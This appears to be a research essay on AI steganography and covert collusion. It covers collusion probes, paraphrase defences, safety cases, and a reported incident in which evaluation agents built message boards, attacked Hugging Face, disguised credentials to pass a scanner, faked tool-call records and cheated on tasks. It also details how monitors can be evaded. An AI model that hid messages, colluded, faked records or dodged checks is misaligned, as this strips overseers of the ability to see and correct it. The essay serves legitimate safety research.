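Rerunning a trusted copy of the model with the same seed can catch a tampered sampler, but not a model whose own probabilities encode the message, because the copy has the same probabilities and picks the same tokens. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude this case, which covers any model that has learned to hide messages in its own reasoning.

*Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes how a fine-tuned model could leak data from a bank that runs it on its own machines for privacy. The researchers fine-tuned five open models to hide 32-bit secrets from the prompt in natural-looking text. The code divides the space in which a model represents its tokens into two halves, and the model picks each token according to the half it falls in. Replaying the output with the same fine-tuned model would show a match, apart from the usual numerical errors. Replaying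 it with the original model would show mismatches, but the same is true of output from any harmlessly fine-tuned model. The researchers instead look for signs of the secret in the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and choosing a token.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A model presumably has to represent a message internally before encoding it. A monitor that can read that representation doesn't need the key, however long the key is.

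In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in Rot13 and answer in English. They then applied the logit lens, which uses the activity at an intermediate layer to compute which token the model would produce if it stopped there. They recovered English words while the model was writing in cipher. This was a favourable case for the technique, because Rot13 is a simple cipher and the model had learned English long before it learned the code.

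Another approach is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on simulated committees in which some AI agents secretly colluded. They then applied the probes, without retraining them, to blackjack games in which colluding agents passed information about the cards through public signals. On each of four open models, the best method had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.

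Claude models that read only the transcripts could not separate the colluding games from the honest ones. Even after seeing a few examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs. A probe is a far simpler program than Claude Sonnet, so access to the model's internal activity mattered more here than the monitor's capability.

These scores may overstate what the probes can detect. Every colluder in the training data had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction along with a note that they had decided to refuse. A probe built by Rose and colleagues' method could not tell the colluders from the refusers (AUROC 0.46).

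When Mohsin and Rahman included refusers in the training data, the probe's AUROC rose to 1.00. It fell to 0.61 when they rescored the same public messages without the instruction or the agents' private messages in the context. With two larger models, and in a second task about reviewing code, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. The probe also flagged 59% of the attempts in which the colluders had received the instruction but never acted on it.

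Some signal of the decision to collude remained. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions, let each one choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on their choices. With the instruction removed, the probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73. When used as a monitor with the instruction in place, it caught 45% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

They also trained the goal of colluding into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. This is closer to a model that has learned to hide messages by itself. The probes identified these agents with an AUROC of 0.995, but they may have detected some other trace of the extra training.

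Rose and colleagues also tested their probes on agents that colluded without instructions. In one set of 229 colluding episodes, the agents mentioned their coordination in the transcript only twice, so a text monitor had little to find. The probes generalized only partly to uninstructed collusion.

### Destroying a message without finding it

A monitor can also change the text to try to destroy any hidden message, as wartime censors did when they deleted sentences at random. Cryptographers call such a monitor *active*. It doesn't have to detect anything, so a proof that stegotext looks like covertext offers no protection against it.

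"Yes" and "sure" mean the same thing, so a warden can replace the woman's replies with fresh draws from the same channel without harming an honest conversation. If he replaces one reply in five, the one-bit scheme of Hopper and colleagues needs about 235 replies per hidden bit instead of 150. If he replaces them all, no hidden bits get through, however long the key is. But if the prisoners hide their message in the choice between "yes" and "no", he can't replace the replies without changing the answers.

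Hopper and colleagues prove a general limit on how much disruption a scheme can survive. They state it in terms of mutual information, which measures how much the altered message still reveals about the original, and assume that the monitor makes the most damaging changes allowed. If those changes can remove all of this information, no scheme survives. For cases where enough remains, they construct an efficient scheme that hides messages at close to the best possible rate, provided the sender can sample the channel repeatedly.

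Whether a message hidden in a language model's output survives therefore depends on how much of the text a monitor can change while keeping it useful.

### Six codes and two paraphrasers

Anwar and colleagues tested this on summaries of loan applications. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to hide an applicant's nationality in six ways, two each in the layout, the wording and the content. These included the codes based on capital letters in headings and on complaints about missing information. As in the earlier loan experiment, a receiver that knew the code could always make the right decision, while one with only the financial facts could do so about 70% of the time.

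The researchers then had the original, untrained version of the model paraphrase the summaries with one of two prompts. The mild prompt was adapted from one Fabien Roger wrote for maths reasoning at Anthropic. With the aggressive prompt, the model had to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure while keeping the meaning. The table shows the gap in accuracy between receiver and monitor, in percentage points.

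| How the summary shows nationality | Original | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 52 | 51 | 13 |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Active or passive sentences | 27 | −23 | −21 |
| Complaints about missing information | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Good or bad light on the same facts | 28 | 29 | 30 |

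Mild paraphrasing reduced the receiver to guessing for only one code, which used the choice between active and passive sentences. Aggressive paraphrasing weakened all the codes based on layout or wording, but the two based on content survived almost intact, because a paraphraser that preserves a text's meaning must also preserve a code contained in that meaning.

The gaps were negative because the receiver had learned to rely on its code. When the code stopped working, the receiver did worse than the monitor, which still used the financial facts. A negative gap doesn't prove that the hidden information is gone. After aggressive paraphrasing of the "employment" code, the receiver was right only 38% of the time. Reversing its answers would have made it right 62% of the time, so part of the signal may have survived in altered form. A receiver trained on paraphrased summaries might recover more.

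Aggressive paraphrasing also damaged honest content. A model that compared 600 paraphrases with their originals found damage in 16%. In one case, the paraphraser turned yearly expenses into monthly ones without changing the figure, a twelvefold error. On summaries with no code, paraphrasing reduced the monitor's accuracy from 67% to 59% on applications that it should have rejected.

A paraphraser can also translate a code instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to rewrite the coin-flip reasoning that used "Sun", "Moon", "East" and "West". The training rewarded rewrites that narrowed the gap between receiver and monitor and penalised those that changed the receiver's answer. The gap almost disappeared, mainly because the monitor could now use the text. A paraphraser trained only to keep the answers correct and unchanged had no such effect. Training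 to narrow the gap requires access to the receiver and a task that depends on the hidden information, so it isn't a general way to remove unknown codes from text.

### The paraphrase-and-retrain test

Anthropic has used paraphrasing to test whether a model depends on a code in its own reasoning. Anwar and colleagues describe the procedure, which Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4.6:

1. Collect reasoning that led to correct answers from a model that has gone through reinforcement learning.
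2. Have another model paraphrase it.
3. Train one copy of the base model, as it was before reinforcement learning, on the original reasoning and another copy on the paraphrases.
4. Compare how well the two copies solve new problems.

If the copies do equally well, the model's success apparently didn't depend on anything that paraphrasing removed. But a code may have survived paraphrasing, in which case both copies could learn it, or there may have been too few examples for either copy to learn it. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, paraphrasing may have removed a code, or it may have spoiled honest reasoning or made it harder to learn from. According to Anwar and colleagues, Roger pointed out such problems when he proposed the test.

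Five of the six codes in the loan experiments survived the mild paraphraser at least in part, so survival is a serious possibility. An equal result is still evidence against the kinds of code that a laboratory's paraphraser reliably removes. Also, the researchers planted the codes in the loan experiments, and a loan summary leaves more room for slanting the content than a maths solution does. Codes that emerge on their own during training may be less consistent and easier to disrupt.

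Anwar and colleagues measured only whether the codes survived paraphrasing, and didn't train fresh copies of a base model on the results. A laboratory could find out which codes its own test would miss by planting known ones in a model and running the whole procedure on it.

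## What evaluations and incident reports show about real senders

Researchers planted nearly all the codes in the experiments so far. The sender in the proofs is stronger than a model following one of these codes. She samples ordinary messages with exactly the right probabilities, shares a long random key with the receiver and makes no encoding mistakes. If real models fall short of this, monitors can do better against them than the proofs imply.

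### When hiding pays

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) described how groups of AI agents might come to hide messages from the people running them. The agents work together over channels that a monitor can read. In some versions, the monitor can also inspect the agents' internal states, insert messages or modify the agents. The agents may use encryption only if the monitor can decrypt it, so they have to hide anything they want to keep from the monitor.

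Agents can learn to hide messages without intending to deceive. Suppose developers score trading agents on their profits and subtract points for any collusion they notice. Agents that collude unnoticed get the extra profit without losing points, so training for a high score favours hidden messages over honest work and open collusion. Motwani and colleagues also rank honest work above open collusion, but that ranking holds only if the penalty exceeds the extra profit.

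Their argument assumes that hiding always works. When it sometimes fails, the monitor's advantage decides whether the risk is worth taking. Let collusion add $G$ to an agent's score, and let every alarm cost it $P$, including false alarms. An agent that colludes in secret gains $G$ and triggers more alarms than an honest one, so secret collusion pays only if

$$G>P\times\text{advantage}.$$

If the penalty is ten times the gain, secret collusion has a negative expected payoff whenever the detector's advantage exceeds 0.1. A detector that does little better than guessing can therefore deter collusion if the penalty is high enough. No penalty can deter collusion through a perfectly secure scheme, because the detector's advantage against it is zero.

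### What GPT-4 could do by itself

Motwani and colleagues listed the skills that different kinds of steganography require and tested models on them. To use a scheme that is secure against efficient monitors, a model has to sample from its own distribution of text and run a cipher or a pseudorandom generator. For perfect security, it also has to know its own next-word probabilities, remember a random key as long as the message, and match encrypted bits to words without changing the words' probabilities.

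The strongest model tested was GPT-4, released in 2023. It could not carry out encryption with a shared key unaided, though it could sometimes imitate sampling from itself and sometimes write out plausible probabilities in toy settings. It managed the most efficient form of the matching step only for distributions with two outcomes, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Even with a simple Caesar cipher (the family that includes Rot13), it succeeded in encoding and then decoding a text only 54% of the time.

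In a test where an overseer read the messages, GPT-4 agents coordinated through altered covertext without being caught in about 26% of attempts. The other 74% include attempts in which the receiver misread the message, as well as those the overseer caught. The result also lacks a false-alarm rate, so it can't be converted into an advantage.

Motwani and colleagues concluded that monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain the risk from the models of the time. But steganographic abilities had improved with each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and the researchers warned that the balance might shift towards the senders even when the overseer was equally capable.

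### A code without a key

Motwani and colleagues tested whether copies of GPT-4 could choose the same code without ever exchanging a secret. They asked each copy to pick an encoding scheme independently and counted how often the choices matched.

A monitor can play this game too. If a copy picks scheme $i$ with probability $p_i$, two copies agree with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$. The most popular scheme has a probability somewhere between this number and its square root. A monitor that runs its own copy many times can find the most popular scheme and guess that the sender is using it:

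| What the copies had to agree on | Agreement | Equivalent key length | Chance that the monitor's guess is right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A simple scheme | 56% | 0.8 bits | 56–75% |
| A scheme written as Python code | 22% | 2.2 bits | 22–47% |
| A complex scheme | 16% | 2.6 bits | 16–40% |

Each key length in the table is the length of a random key that two strangers would both guess as often as the copies agree. All three lengths are tiny compared with 128 bits, and the monitor can guess more than once. If copies agreed on a scheme 99% of the time, the monitor could guess it at least 99% of the time. So without a secret, a code that the copies agree on more reliably is also easier for the monitor to find.

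This works best if the monitor is a copy of the sender, since a different model may have different habits. But there is least reason to trust a copy, because whatever led the sender to hide messages may affect the copy too.

Agents can hide messages better if the monitor doesn't know something in their instructions or earlier conversation. The codebook for Anwar and colleagues' coin-flip puzzles was a small secret of this kind. Training can also teach a model a code, but the code isn't always reliable. After training on the largest number of examples, the version of GPT-4.1 (a 2025 model) that wrote in cipher could no longer read most of its own text.

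More recent agents may need less help. *Despite Instructions*, a 2026 paper, carries the subtitle "Frontier Agents Improvise Covert Channels at Test Time".

### A model with a tool and a key

GPT-4's failures at cryptography largely disappeared when Motwani and colleagues let it run code. It could then encrypt messages and compute the matching between encrypted bits and words. Because a program runs every step of a cipher correctly, a model with a code tool and a key can meet two of the theory's three assumptions about the sender.

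The exact sampler is harder to obtain. Most practical schemes need the receiver to reproduce the sender's probabilities, which means running the same model on the same preceding text with the same settings. According to *Feedback Coding Enables Inference-Time Covert Agentic Communication* (2026), independently deployed agents rarely share these probabilities. The paper proposes a way around this requirement, so the requirement may not protect monitors for long.

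The sender and receiver also need a way to get a shared key. In one case study by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 had confidential information about companies and instructions not to share it. It refused to give a user investment advice based on this information until the user supplied shared knowledge that could serve as a codebook and that the overseer supposedly lacked. Then it passed the information on. The resulting code was statistically detectable and easy for people to read, so the result is stronger evidence of GPT-4's willingness to hide messages than of its skill at hiding them.

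A monitor that records tool calls can detect that an agent ran an encryption program, even if the resulting message is indistinguishable from covertext. There would be no tool call to record if the model did the same computation internally. Motwani and colleagues argue that a large enough network can compute a cryptographic hash function in its layers and so produce its own pseudorandom numbers, but GPT-4's failure at encryption shows that a capable model may not have learned to do this kind of computation.

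### Hidden reasoning in safety cases

AI companies now use steganography tests to support broader claims about safety. In its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, Anthropic argues that the model could not have undermined the company's assessment of its alignment. The supporting evidence includes steganography evaluations, the faithfulness of the model's reasoning, and its limited reliability on complex tasks. Another Anthropic risk report has the same structure. Anthropic also ran the paraphrase-and-retrain test on Opus 4.6, which can miss any code that survives paraphrasing.

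These tests matter because developers learn about a model's goals partly by reading its reasoning. If the model could reason in a code, an innocent-looking transcript would be much weaker evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports "no new concerning alignment properties". The weight of this overall judgment depends partly on how well the underlying tests would have exposed hidden reasoning.

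A failed attempt at steganography shows only that the model didn't succeed with that prompt, that task and that amount of effort. A model that recognised the test could fail on purpose. Rare successes are also easy to miss. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing all 300 attempts in a test. But if 20,000 agents with the same success rate each tried once, about 200 would succeed.

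### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

The largest known case of unauthorised communication between AI agents involved very little hiding. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research wrote it.

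About 1,200 agents found they could leave messages for each other in an internal software repository. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many had tasks they could not solve in the intended way and were looking for ways to cheat. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

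Neither METR nor OpenAI describes any hidden encoding in the messages. The agents wrote in compressed but readable English and began each message with the same two letters, apparently to put it at the top of a listing. METR could sort about 93% of 1.2 million entries by type using simple text patterns. Most entries were pieces of files. The agents had encoded the files in a standard format and split them because each entry could hold only a short text. METR identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them.

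The agents used cryptography to prove who they were. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents published public keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. A signature doesn't hide anything, but agents that can sign messages with a code library can probably encrypt them too. They also had a place to publish keys, and in von Ahn and Hopper's public-key schemes, two strangers can use published keys to start a hidden conversation. The lack of a shared secret is probably no longer much of an obstacle for agents of this generation with access to code.

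### Why nobody stopped them

A monitor with little computing power could have found the board by searching the repository's directory names for the shared prefix. A person who read a few dozen entries would have seen that agents were talking to each other.

People at OpenAI saw earlier message boards. An internal team noticed an agent using one around 26 May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' heavy use crashed the repository on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents had set up new boards by the next day.

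According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the board existed or how significant it was. OpenAI detected further suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The monitoring failed because nobody was reading this channel systematically and nobody acted on an early alarm. A more capable monitor would have helped only if someone had used it on this channel and acted on its findings.

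OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because one agent's reasoning included the words "We've found other agents!" But OpenAI also used hindsight to make its reviews of reasoning better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the claim is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar case. The system also depends on agents continuing to reason in readable language.

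### What the agents did try to conceal

The agents often tried to get past automated checks. When a scanner rejected files that contained a stolen credential, one agent planned to disguise part of the credential so that the scanner would not recognise it. Others wrote harmless-sounding descriptions for malicious software changes. These tricks defeat a particular test and would not fool a monitor that ran different tests.

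Agents also learned to fake tool calls, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. METR found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases it found were small experiments, and the agents had to set up the trick in ways that the transcript recorded. Still, a monitor that watches for encryption programs to catch hidden messages needs a record that the agents can't alter.

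METR searched for agents that manipulated their reasoning to fool the automated scorer and found no evidence of any. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would check their actions but not their reasoning. They also rarely mentioned evading human reviewers in their reasoning.

METR's investigation can't rule out that some agents hid messages as well. METR ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving humans and communicating outside the main board, but none specifically for hidden encodings. What a search finds depends heavily on what it targets. An early search for deception missed the faked tool calls, and METR added a dedicated search only after follow-up work had uncovered them.

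The same part of the repository contained another 18.8 million entries. METR and an OpenAI researcher concluded that they did not look like intentional communication. But good stegotext wouldn't look like it either, and at one bit each, the entries could have carried more than two megabytes of hidden data.

METR also had to rely on AI agents to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and it could not rule out that they had misled the investigators. The agents reading the transcripts were therefore not trusted monitors in the sense Anwar and colleagues require.

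Discovered incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. This one overloaded a server and ended in a break-in at another company. Agents that quietly passed each other test answers in ordinary-looking text might cause neither. An investigator could still look for agents that use information with no visible source, such as a password they neither found nor received in a visible message. METR traced many messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and this check could start from such records.

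The agents may also have had little reason to hide their messages. If open communication isn't penalised, it brings the same benefit as secret communication with less effort. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, while more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply.

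OpenAI plans to discourage unsafe behaviour more widely during training. If the training penalises only the messages that a monitor recognises, the inequality above predicts that models will start to benefit from hiding messages wherever the monitor's advantage is small. METR reports that OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' reasoning, which should at least reduce the pressure to hide messages in that reasoning.
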